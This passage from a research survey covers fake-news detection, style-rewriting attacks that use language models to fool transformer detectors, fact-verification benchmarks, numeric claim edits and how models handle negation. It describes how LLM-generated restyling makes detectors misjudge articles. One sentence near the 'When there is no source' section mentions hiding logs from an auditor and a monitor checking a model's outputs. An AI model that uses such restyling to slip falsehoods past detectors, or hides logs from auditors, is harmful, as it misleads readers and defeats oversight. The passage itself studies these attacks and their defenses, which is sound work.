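An attacker can also keep an article's false claims and change its style. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, rewrite false articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and real articles in the style of the tabloids National Enquirer and The Sun. They tested 13 fake-news detectors on political news from PolitiFact, celebrity news from GossipCop, and LUN, a collection of reliable and unreliable news. Every detector got worse, with F1 falling by as much as 38 points.

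Their defense, SheepDog, trains a detector to ignore style. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone and one in a sensational or emotional tone. Training penalizes the detector for misclassifying the original article and for classifying the rewritten versions differently from the original. The detector also learns to predict which of four problems, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 found in each false article. The table shows F1 scores for SheepDog and for RoBERTa, the model it builds on, when the attacker imitates CNN and the National Enquirer.

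| Detector and test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original articles | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, restyled articles | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog, restyled articles | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog trained without rewritten versions, restyled articles | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |

The rewritten versions account for almost all of the improvement. SheepDog also did better than RoBERTa on the original LUN articles, with an F1 of 93.0. The publishers in LUN's test set do not appear in its training set, so a detector that has learned the habits of particular publishers is at a disadvantage even on the original articles.

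SheepDog uses four fixed instructions for rewriting. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, instead search for the instructions that most confuse the current detector. In each of ten rounds, their system, AdStyle, gives a language model the earlier instructions and their results, and prompts it for new ones. It tests 30 candidates on a small sample of articles and keeps three, favoring instructions that bring the detector close to guessing, differ from one another and preserve the articles' meaning. The detector then trains on articles rewritten in those styles. Some of the styles, such as "a malevolent and apocalyptic tone", are ones no newspaper would use.

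AdStyle's average AUC on restyled PolitiFact articles was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for SheepDog and 0.85 for an ordinary detector. With only a tenth of the training data, the scores were 0.78, 0.65 and 0.61. On GossipCop, with all the training data, AdStyle scored only slightly higher than SheepDog (0.872 compared with 0.867).

### What training for indifference to style can fix

Training with SheepDog or AdStyle makes a detector less likely to label a false story true because it sounds like CNN, or a true story false because it sounds like a tabloid.

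But training a detector to ignore style does not teach it to recognize truth. A detector that learns to give "Norwood has sued Calvex" the same verdict in any style has learned nothing about "Norwood has not sued Calvex", which has the same style and the opposite truth value. Contrastive pairs would not solve this either. They work for movie reviews because anyone can tell from a review whether it is positive. Nobody can tell from the news item alone whether Norwood has sued, so the detector has no general rule about lawsuits to learn and needs a source to check the claim against.

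The detectors that score 80 or 90 percent without any source probably rely on other regularities in the collections, such as which topics and names tend to appear in false stories. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how completely a trained detector can depend on such regularities. The researchers used a language model to rewrite articles so that, for example, simple wording went with one label and complex wording with the other during training, and then reversed the link in the test. Across 16 collections, BERT's average accuracy fell from 78 percent to 7 percent, far below guessing, because it had learned to classify articles by their vocabulary. Some detectors trained on articles with an artificial link between tone and truth even worked reasonably well as classifiers of positive and negative tone.

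Two of the collections contain claims made false by distorting one answer, such as "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". The researchers split the existing claims in one of these collections so that the link between style and truth in the test claims was the reverse of the link in the training claims. The detector DeBERTa was right 47 percent of the time when trained on a random sample, but it got every test claim wrong with the reversed split.

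Language models that were prompted without being trained on the collections were much steadier in the vocabulary test. Llama 3 went from 59 to 57 percent, and Mistral stayed at about 54 percent. They had not learned the misleading rule, but they were not very good at the task to begin with.

Training a detector to ignore style can also do harm if the rewriting changes the facts. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check whether original articles and their sober rewrites supported each other's central claims, and it judged that they did only 86 to 89 percent of the time. Some of the failures may be GPT-3.5's mistakes, but the check covered only central claims, so it could also miss smaller changes. In the paper's sample rewrite, photos of someone smoking marijuana become photos of her "allegedly" smoking it. The training teaches the detector to ignore this small change in what the article claims.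 AdStyle reduces this risk by favoring instructions that preserve meaning, but it includes no examples in which a small change should alter the verdict.

### Tone

Indifference to one aspect of style may not extend to others. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model make real articles more negative and false ones more positive, with instructions not to change any facts. These are the F1 scores on PolitiFact:

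| Detector | Original articles | Articles with changed tone |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 59.8 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 72.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 58.4 | 53.3 |

SheepDog lost about half as much as RoBERTa, so its training helped but did not fully carry over. It had more trouble when the researchers made GossipCop articles neutral, labeling almost everything false and recognizing only 7 percent of the real articles.

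Llama made the opposite mistake and tended to treat a neutral tone as a sign of truth. It correctly flagged 22 of the 45 false PolitiFact articles in their original form. It accepted 10 of those 22 after a neutral rewrite, compared with 4 after a positive rewrite and 2 after a negative one.

Tahmasebi and colleagues' defense, AdSent, rewrites every article in a neutral tone before judging it, in training and in use. Its F1 on neutral articles was 87.8 for PolitiFact and 78.3 for GossipCop. The rewriting should remove the attacker's control over tone, but a faithful neutral rewrite of "Norwood has not sued Calvex" keeps the claim that Norwood has not sued.

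An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals and found factual changes, mostly altered quotations, in three of the ten negative ones and none in the ten neutral ones. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect changes in content. The PolitiFact test set also has only 90 articles.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested whether models become less confident when a rewrite misleads them. They prompted three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Wu and colleagues' restyled articles. On the original LUN articles, Llama 3 was right 87 percent of the time, and its confidence matched its accuracy to within about two percentage points on average. Its accuracy fell to 37 percent under the most damaging attack, yet the models' confidence on LUN stayed near 95 percent across the attacks. A user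 who sent only the uncertain cases to a human would miss most of these errors.

In a further test with Wu and colleagues' four tones, sensational and emotional rewrites caused nearly all of the drop in the models' performance, while objective and neutral ones had little effect. This conflicts with Tahmasebi and colleagues' finding that neutral rewrites are especially hard for Llama. The two studies used different rewriting instructions and different versions of Llama, so the effect of a neutral tone may not be very consistent. Singh and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5 wrote all of their rewrites, and that its sensational prose may be so unusual that it would make the models worse at any task. They did not check this by asking the models about the topic of the same articles.

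### Larger models and human readers

Larger models seem to depend less on style. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) tested four leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on articles from GossipCop. GPT-5.2 labeled 21 percent of real gossip articles and 12 percent of real hard news articles as fake, while DeepSeek labeled 18 and 7 percent as fake. Claude and Gemini made few such errors on either kind.

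If style caused the extra errors, rewriting gossip as hard news should remove them. Lai tried this with 50 real gossip articles. DeepSeek labeled five of them fake before the rewrite and five after, though not the same five. GPT-5.2's count rose from 11 to 16. Claude and Gemini remained mostly correct.

This is weak evidence against a large effect of style. The sample is small, and the rewrites were about 40 percent shorter than the originals, so they changed more than style. The verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran DeepSeek on 249 real articles it had labeled fake, with the same prompt and settings, its verdict changed for 94 of them.

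The models' explanations suggest another cause. In 85 false alarms from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, the models most often treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify. They could not verify such claims from the article's text, which was all they had, but the prompt required them to answer "real" or "fake". DeepSeek caught only 51 percent of 347 false gossip articles, which shows how little the text alone helped it.

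None of these 2026 experiments tests single-word edits, and their false articles may contain many other clues. The experiments show that style still easily misleads smaller models, and that at least some larger ones are harder to mislead but can't reliably recognize false gossip from its text.

Human readers also have trouble telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate short news texts on two separate scales, one for human or machine origin and one for whether the news was legitimate or fake. Many earlier studies offered only "real" or "fake", which left it unclear how to rate a true story written by a machine. Ratings of origin did not differ significantly between human and machine texts. The result was similar for each of the six language models tested, including some with only 7 billion parameters.

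The comparison with human writing is less certain than it sounds, because about 98 percent of the texts were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgments were spread evenly, fewer than 50 concerned human texts, too few to rule out a modest difference. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since the reported minimum of five texts per participant would give more than 5,000 judgments. The models that wrote the texts are old, but text from newer models is unlikely to be easier to spot.

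People who said they were more familiar with fake news judged both origin and authenticity somewhat better. Accuracy also improved with practice over the first 15 to 20 texts, but it declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake".

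## Checking a statement against its source

Anyone with the court record of Norwood's lawsuit can check the news item without considering its style. Norwood is the plaintiff in the record, so "Norwood has not sued Calvex" is false. Researchers call this kind of checking fact verification, and a model that does it a verifier. A verifier can catch edits that style detectors miss, but only if it has the right source and compares the claim with that source closely enough to notice a one-word difference.

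### Supported, refuted or undecided

Verification concerns how a claim c relates to some evidence s. In their study of Wikipedia revisions, Schuster and colleagues write this relation as rel(c, s) and label it by whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or contains too little information to decide. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) used the same three labels in *FEVER*, an older and widely used collection. They made its 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators who had not seen the original sentences labeled each claim.

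Suppose the evidence is "Norwood sued Calvex for $12 million on Monday." It supports "Norwood has sued Calvex" and refutes "Norwood has sued Calvex for $15 million." It is not enough to decide whether any clinics may close.

Evidence refutes a claim only if it contradicts it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, instructs its verifier never to count a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without this rule, a verifier tends to treat gaps in the evidence as errors in the claim, and labels too many claims false.

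These verdicts depend on the source, so they can change even when the claim stays the same. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A verifier that correctly compared the claim with an old copy of her Wikipedia page would still label it supported.

The bound from the previous section explains why evidence helps so much. For style features, a one-word edit leaves the total variation distance close to 0. The bound also applies to features computed from the claim and the evidence together, such as whether both contain the same amount of money. If the evidence is correct, the amounts match in every unedited item and in no item with an altered amount. The distance is then 1, and the best possible accuracy is 100 percent.

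Real verifiers fall short of that, but evidence helps them. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the model RoBERTa labeled 61.5 percent of FEVER claims correctly after training on the claims alone, and 88.9 percent after training on claims with their evidence. In another dataset, Liar-Plus, adding a second text lowered accuracy from 28.7 to 20.5 percent. According to the paper, this happened because the second text is not really evidence for or against the claim.

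### Verifiers that ignore the evidence

Guessing among three labels would give 33 percent, so 61.5 percent is suspiciously high for a model that has seen no evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found a similar score and traced much of it to the wording of the claims. People who had to write a false claim for FEVER often did so by adding a negation. As a result, 83 percent of the uses of "did not" in the training claims were in refuted claims. A verifier can learn to treat "did not" as a sign of falsehood, which again makes it a style detector. Knowledge of the world seemed to matter less, since a simple classifier without evidence scored 57.3 percent with word embeddings that carry some of that knowledge and 54.1 percent with random embeddings.

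To test whether verifiers used the evidence, the researchers took 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER and wrote a second version of each, changing the same fact in both the claim and the evidence. For example, one original pair had the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is English, and in the second version both texts made him American. Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. A model that reads only the claims therefore gets exactly half of the pairs right.

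Three verifiers that scored 81 to 86 percent on ordinary supported and refuted FEVER claims scored only 56 to 59 percent on the new pairs. Giving more weight to training examples that broke the link between wording and label raised BERT's score slightly, from 58 to 62 percent. The verifiers mostly lacked training on similar texts that called for different verdicts.

### Wikipedia revisions as training data

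Schuster and colleagues collected many such texts from Wikipedia's revision history. Their collection, VitaminC, began with about 200 million revisions of popular articles, articles linked from them, and articles on COVID-19. A classifier and then human annotators narrowed these to 107,056 revised sentences in which a fact had changed.

Where they could, writers composed two claims for each revision. The old sentence had to support the first claim and refute the second, and the new sentence had to do the reverse. In one revision, the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany rose from 349 to 444. The claim "There have been more than 400 confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany" is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one. The writers avoided copying exact figures where possible, because a verifier could otherwise succeed by matching words between the claim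 and the sentence.

This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Real revisions mostly concern facts that change often or that editors often get wrong, so the researchers added 163,180 pairs based on invented revisions of FEVER evidence. For example, a verifier should change its verdict on whether a president honored Tom Hanks if the evidence changes, even though editors are unlikely to make such a revision.

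An ALBERT model trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56 percent of the contrastive pairs where the change in evidence called for a new verdict. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86 percent. The same addition raised a larger ALBERT model's rate from 65 to 91 percent.

A changed verdict can still be wrong, so accuracy matters too. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the smaller model's accuracy on real revisions from 55 to 86 percent and lowered its accuracy on FEVER by less than a point. Adding a large general collection of sentence pairs instead raised accuracy on the revisions by only about one point, which suggests that the gain came from the contrast between similar texts.

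These models are from 2019, so their failures are weak evidence of how current models perform. The method is still useful for any model whose training data are older than the facts it has to check, because it tests whether the model follows the evidence it is given or relies on what it learned in training.

### Finding the revisions that matter

Someone with an earlier version of a text can ask the simpler question of whether any fact has changed. Schuster and colleagues tested this on old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences, without any outside source.

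| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.71 |
| ALBERT, trained to recognize paraphrases | 0.72 |
| Simple network, changed words only | 0.80 |
| ALBERT, changed words only | 0.90 |
| ALBERT, both full sentences | 0.92 |

The paraphrase detector scored an F1 of 93 on its own test but barely beat edit distance here. Its training data came from software that swapped words around or translated sentences back and forth, and real editors rarely make changes like that. Most of the useful information was in the changed words, since the rest of the sentence added only two points.

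The best model's AUC of 0.92 may understate how well it would do on everyday revisions. A classifier had already screened the revisions used in the test, so the harmless ones that remained were probably harder than usual to recognize.

Even a perfect detector of factual revisions would not show which version is true. It would flag both a vandal's change to a correct figure and the edit that restores it. A reviewer can use the detector to find edits to check, but still needs a source to check them against.

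### Six ways to change a number

Numbers are a good test for verifiers because a wrong number looks as natural as a right one. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Peter Aarnes and Vinay Setty tested this on real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. The evidence for each claim was typically about 500 words, with summaries of the fact-checkers' verdicts removed.

The researchers altered the numbers in six ways. The table covers true claims that the edits were meant to make false. It compares GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no special training for the task, with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on altered and unaltered claims.

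| Kind of edit | Example | Claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | "3.5%" becomes "six percent" | 216 | 86% | 96% |
| Approximation | "50 years" becomes "about 5 years" | 139 | 93% | 96% |
| Range | "30 million" becomes "10–15 million" | 190 | 93% | 96% |
| Random | "12 points" becomes "47 points" | 216 | 90% | 99.5% |
| Minus sign | "5%" becomes "-5%" | 52 | 39% | 98% |
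| Masking | "3.5%" becomes "####" | 216 | 17% | 100% |
| All | | 1,029 | 74% | 97.7% |

GPT-5.4 Pro, a large general model, scored between 86 and 93 percent on four of the six kinds. Its low scores on the other two brought its average far below that of the small trained model.

Masking is a dubious test. "The unemployment rate fell to ####" gives no figure for the evidence to contradict, so under the three-way definition it isn't refuted. "Not enough information" is also an awkward fit, because the information is missing from the claim rather than from the evidence. The study allowed only "true" and "false" as answers, and counted masked claims as false because they omit the number.

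A model could reasonably treat the symbols as a blank, find the number in the evidence and answer "true". Models often did this in *NumPert*, an earlier study by the same researchers, according to the models' written reasoning. When the prompt included one example of each kind of edit, with masking labeled false, Qwen3-32B's score on masked claims rose from 16 to 68 percent, so it seems to have needed to know the convention. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose only from 26 to 29 percent.

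The minus sign is a fairer test, because a rise of 5 percent and a fall of 5 percent are different facts. Models tended to dismiss the sign as a typo. A human reader might do the same, but a verifier should at least notice the discrepancy. GPT-5.4 Pro's 39 percent comes from only about 50 claims.

Fine-tuning helped, but by less than the headline gap of 24 points. Leaving out the masked claims would raise GPT-5.4 Pro's average to about 87 percent and lower the fine-tuned model's to about 97, a gap of 10 points. Leaving out the minus signs as well would reduce the gap to about 7 points. Some of the remaining labels may also be wrong. One of the paper's examples changes "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed", which is still true if more than 30 million people filed.

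### Edits that the training left out

Ordinary training made the 8B model much worse at catching edits. When the researchers fine-tuned it on unaltered claims only, it accepted 96 percent of the original true claims but caught only 9 percent of the edits that made them false. It had apparently learned to recognize what true claims in the collection looked like, and a claim with one wrong number still looked like a true one. This is another example of excessive invariance, and it occurred even though the model was given the correct number in the source.

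Training on altered claims fixed this for the six kinds of edit in the study. An attacker could use a different kind, so the researchers also left one kind at a time out of training and tested the model on it. In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy on edits that make a true claim false. The second, where there is one, is accuracy on harmless edits of the same kind, such as changing "3.5%" to "three point five percent".

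| Kind of edit tested | No fine-tuning | Trained on the other kinds | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 70 / 87 | 62 / 93 | 96 / 91 |
| Approximation | 85 / 81 | 98 / 54 | 96 / 89 |
| Range | 82 / 85 | 95 / 66 | 96 / 93 |
| Random | 87 | 94 | 99.5 |
| Minus sign | 27 | 67 | 98 |
| Masking | 9 | 13 | 100 |

Masking did not carry over at all. In training, masked claims were always false, so a model could reach 100 percent by learning that "####" means "false", without comparing anything. Training on the other kinds helped somewhat with minus signs, but the model did worse on numeration than before any fine-tuning.

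Approximations and ranges seem to carry over well, and the paper treats approximations as redundant in training for that reason. The harmless edits suggest otherwise. A model that had never trained on approximations caught 98 percent of the false ones, but it also rejected nearly half of the true ones. It had become suspicious of the word "about". If the scores for harmful and harmless edits count equally, the model did no better on any of the first three kinds than it had without fine-tuning, as long as that kind was missing from its training. (The scores without fine-tuning are somewhat flattering, since they leave out answers in the wrong format, which were between a tenth and a fifth of the total.)

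The paper's other evidence that the fully trained model really compares numbers is weaker than it looks. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by 7.5 points when the new number was within 10 percent of the old one, but by only 2.9 points when it was off by more than 100 percent. A model that had only learned to spot signs of editing should improve most on the conspicuous edits. But the untrained model already got 97 percent of those right, so it had little room to improve. Measured as a share of errors, fine-tuning helped more on the conspicuous edits, where it removed 88 percent of errors, than on the closest numbers, where it removed 62 percent.

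After training on all six kinds, the model accepted 91 percent of true claims with harmless edits, less than the model trained only on unaltered claims (96 percent) but more than the model without fine-tuning (85 percent) and GPT-5.4 Pro (80 percent). These tests used a compressed version of the 8B model. The uncompressed version without fine-tuning scored 97 percent, but that excludes the roughly 40 percent of its answers that were in the wrong format.

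Prompts can have a similar drawback. In *NumPert*, showing Gemini 2.5 Flash examples of altered claims raised its accuracy on minus-sign changes from 59 to 88 percent when it reasoned before answering. But the share of unaltered true claims it accepted fell from 72 to 63 percent.

### When the evidence changes instead

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* altered only the claims in its training data, not the evidence. It then tested the reverse on 5,227 pairs from VitaminC, in which the claim stays the same and a number in the evidence changes. The 8B model got both halves of a pair right 84 percent of the time without fine-tuning, but only 54 percent of the time after fine-tuning on altered claims.

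The fine-tuned model tended to accept numbers that were close to a claim's limit but on the wrong side of it. For example, it accepted $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". Training had apparently taught it to check whether two numbers were close, which works when an edit moves a number away from the evidence but fails when the claim sets a limit. Explaining this mistake in the prompt recovered only about half of the loss. Some of the difference between the fine-tuned and original models is probably because the original wrote several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before its verdict, while the fine-tuned model gave only a verdict.

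Training on VitaminC raised the score on the pairs to 97 percent, but the resulting model scored only 81 percent on the fact-checkers' claims, compared with 98 percent for the model trained on those claims. Training on both collections gave 97 percent on the pairs and 98 percent on the claims. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to handle each kind of change, but only after someone has thought of that kind of change.

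All of these tests supplied the correct evidence, but in practice a verifier often has to find it. Early systems struggled to do so. The best system Thorne and colleagues built labeled 51 percent of FEVER claims correctly, but only 32 percent when it also had to find the right evidence. Search has improved a great deal since 2018, but a verifier given an article about a different lawsuit will still answer confidently about the wrong case or, at best, give no answer.

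### Mistakes that newspapers had to correct

Researchers invented most of the edits described so far. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) studies which errors people actually make by sorting 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023.

| Error | Example (wrong, then right) | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Washington State", "Oregon State" | 57 |
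| Whole phrase | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte", "criticized KPMG" | 30 |
| Number with the same number of digits | "30 million yen", "35 million yen" | 29 |
| Date | "June 2020", "June 2021" | 24 |
| Wrong characters with the same sound | two spellings of the surname Honda | 23 |
| Related term | "sales", "operating profit" | 18 |
| Number of digits | "two tons", "20 thousand tons" | 15 |
| Opposite | "employment rate", "unemployment rate" | 14 |
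| Unit or period | "per barrel", "per gallon" | 11 |
| Other word | "proposed", "is expected to propose" | 9 |
| Grammar | "11th 1st", "November 1st" | 4 |

About 85 percent of the corrections concern a word or a number, so small meaning-changing edits resemble the mistakes that journalists make by accident. Names were the most common category, both in these corrections and in 122 later ones. There is no category for adding or dropping a "not", an edit that researchers often use. The closest is "opposite", with 14 cases. The counts cover only errors that editors missed and someone later reported, and a stray "not" may be easy to catch before publication.

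The researchers then tested how well models find such errors without any source. They made 1,200 test articles from Nikkei stories, leaving 100 unaltered and using a program to insert one kind of error into the rest. When asked to mark the wrong words, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 79 percent and a recall of 39 percent, for an F1 of 52. Two 8B models scored 36 and 31 after fine-tuning on similar errors.

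GPT-5.4 was usually right when it marked a word, but it missed most of the errors. Its precision would be lower in a newsroom, where far fewer than 11 in 12 articles contain a mistake. On 147 real corrections, its F1 was only 17. The real errors had already seemed plausible to a writer and an editor, which presumably makes them harder to find than the program's random ones.

The models were best at finding errors when the context revealed them, as in a story about a company whose stores "decreased" from 306 to 693. They did worse when finding the error required outside knowledge, such as the fact that a certain private banker had worked for Donald Trump and not Barack Obama. Wrong units and wrong numbers of digits were easier to find than most errors, because they often lead to absurd results, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams.

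The test articles were from December 2020, so a model released years later could have learned about many of the events in training. It would not have that advantage with this morning's news. But an editor would normally give a model the reporter's notes or let it search, and the study did not test either.

### When there is no source

Sometimes a source exists and the verifier doesn't have it. But there may be nothing to compare the first report of an event with, and one person's account may be the only record of a private conversation. The verifier then has only the text and its own background knowledge.

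Contradictions within a text are easier to catch than plausible falsehoods. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models questions with and without errors, based on the same background information. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 75 percent of the error-free questions, 45 percent of those that contradicted themselves and 15 percent of those that contained a plausible false assumption. Breaking each question into statements and checking them individually and against one another helped several models considerably. For example, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions with errors from 70 to 85 percent.

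No such procedure would help with "Norwood has not sued Calvex" if the verifier has no information about the two parties. The correct verdict is "not enough information", and a system limited to "true" or "false" can only guess.

Statements of purpose, like the earlier one about hiding logs from an auditor, are even harder to check. A monitor that has the correct solution to a math problem can check a model's answer against it, but it may only be able to check a stated purpose against an earlier copy of the same sentence or what the writer does next.

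## How language models handle the word "not"

A verifier with the right source will still give the wrong verdict if it misreads the claim. Adding "not" to the claim is a simple way to test for this. Older language models often ignored the word, and newer ones still make mistakes with it. Researchers measure this in three ways, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another. They can check whether the model's internal state changes when someone adds "not", whether its answer changes correctly, or whether it can tell if the negated sentence is true.

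*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that a reader who recognizes the word "not" also has to find its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to.

### Repeating the old answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tests whether models change their answers when a prompt is negated. The researchers made 105,048 pairs by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to prompts from six benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", which a model can answer correctly with any other city. The table covers only cases in which the model answered the original question correctly.

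| Model | Changed its answer | New answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 98% |

The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the best open models, though neither is now its developer's strongest model.

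The open models repeated their original answer to a negated question more often when they were more confident in it, although greater confidence should make that answer easier to avoid. The models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and they repeated their original answer much more often when it was one of these.

### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

To find out why, the researchers looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every word. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and others called neurons transform it. The model predicts the next word from the numbers for the prompt's last word.

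In Gemma, "not" first affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers, its effect reaches the last position, where it is similar for every question. The change at that position had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change across questions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

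They then subtracted the mean change from the model's internal state while it processed negated questions. This restored the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases, so the change is at least part of why the model answers differently.

It has three effects in later layers:

- Heads that retrieve the original answer pay less attention to the word that leads to it, such as "Spain".
- Other heads bring in more information about the kind of answer required, such as a city.
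- Some neurons promote particular answers of that kind, such as "Paris", largely regardless of what the original answer was.

The model weakens the original answer and promotes a usual substitute, rather than using the original answer to work out what to exclude. This fails if the substitute is the answer the model should avoid.

The same changes were weaker when the model repeated itself. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model succeeded, and from 38 to 17 percent when it failed. The paper concludes that the model doesn't suppress the original answer enough. However, cutting the selected heads off from those words stopped only 5 percent of the repetitions, while doubling the changes in the selected neurons stopped 41 percent. Promoting an alternative answer may therefore matter more than suppressing the original one, although heads outside the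 selection could have supplied the original answer.

The researchers' training method, ALiT, strengthens the model's own reaction to "not". For each question, it compares the model's predictions with and without "not" and exaggerates the difference until another answer leads by a required margin, which is larger if the model was more confident in its original answer. The model then trains on the exaggerated predictions, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, the collection of factual questions used for training. Variety is the share of answers other than the most common one.

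| Training | Changed its answer | Right kind of answer | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 99.7% | 91% |
| ALiT | 97% | 99.9% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 97% | 100% | 8% |
| Preference training | 100% | 43% | 74% |

Fine-tuning on sample answers taught the model to give nearly the same substitute every time. Preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers, often produced the wrong kind of answer. ALiT avoided both problems and raised the rate on the other five benchmarks from 47 to 85 percent, with little effect on general ability.

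It helped less when the original answer was also the model's favorite, raising the rate only from 34 to 40 percent. The paper gives 67 percent for all other cases. Groups at 40 and 67 percent can't average to an overall rate of 85 or 97 percent, so the two sets of figures presumably cover different selections of questions.

### An odd question

People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" The question has thousands of correct answers and no obvious purpose, so a model might reasonably treat "not" as a typing error and answer "Madrid". The study did not screen out such questions. Its instructions were to check them for grammar, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility".

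GPT-5.6 Luna did that checking and scored all the answers, although it was also one of the models tested. This overlap is probably less serious than it looks, because Luna agreed with human reviewers 98 percent of the time on whether an answer was a repetition. But the reviewers checked only Gemma's answers, not Luna's own.

The idea that models assume a typing error doesn't explain all the results. It doesn't explain why repetition should depend on whether the original answer is also the model's preferred answer. One of the benchmarks also uses unfinished statements instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Completing this with "association football player" makes the sentence false, because Chiesa was a footballer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer on only 44 percent of these items, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 51 percent.

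Rewording a negation can greatly affect a model's accuracy even when the logic stays the same. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with "probably", "might" or "must". Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between negations with the same meaning, such as "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". In ordinary English, the second can sound as if the speaker expects a yes.

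Many of the models were also biased toward "yes" or toward "no". Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct or on questions where "no" is correct, whichever was lower. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

The main weakness of the capital question is that the model has to produce a new answer, whereas someone checking a report reads a whole sentence and decides whether it is right. The repetition rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a model would overlook a "not" in a report. CondaQA, one of the tests that *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes, is closer to checking a report because it tests reasoning about negation in context.

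### When the model reacts but still answers wrongly

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured models' internal reaction to "not" separately from whether their answers were correct. They gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "not". For each pair, they compared the model's scores for two possible next words, one correct without "not" and one correct with it.

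Let Δ be the model's score for the word that is correct with "not", minus its score for the other word. A model is accurate on a negated sentence if Δ is above zero, and sensitive to negation if adding "not" raises Δ. If adding "not" raises Δ from −5 to −1, the model is sensitive to negation but still gives the wrong word a higher score.

The models were sensitive to "not" in 95 to 98 percent of pairs. They chose correctly in 92 to 97 percent of the sentences without "not", but in only 45 to 58 percent of the negated sentences, where guessing would give 50 percent. Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, since any shift in the right direction counts, but it does show that the models don't ignore the word.

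Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to attention heads in the later layers. These heads promote words that often appear near the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian", whether or not the sentence contains "not". When the researchers stopped later layers from bringing information to the last position, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best cutoff layer for each model. Even with that cutoff, about a third of the answers were wrong.

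They also found that the middle layers build a representation of the negated idea, promoting "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". A language model used to label the results found related words among the most strongly promoted ones in over 80 percent of examples, and signs that the original idea was being suppressed in just over 30 percent.

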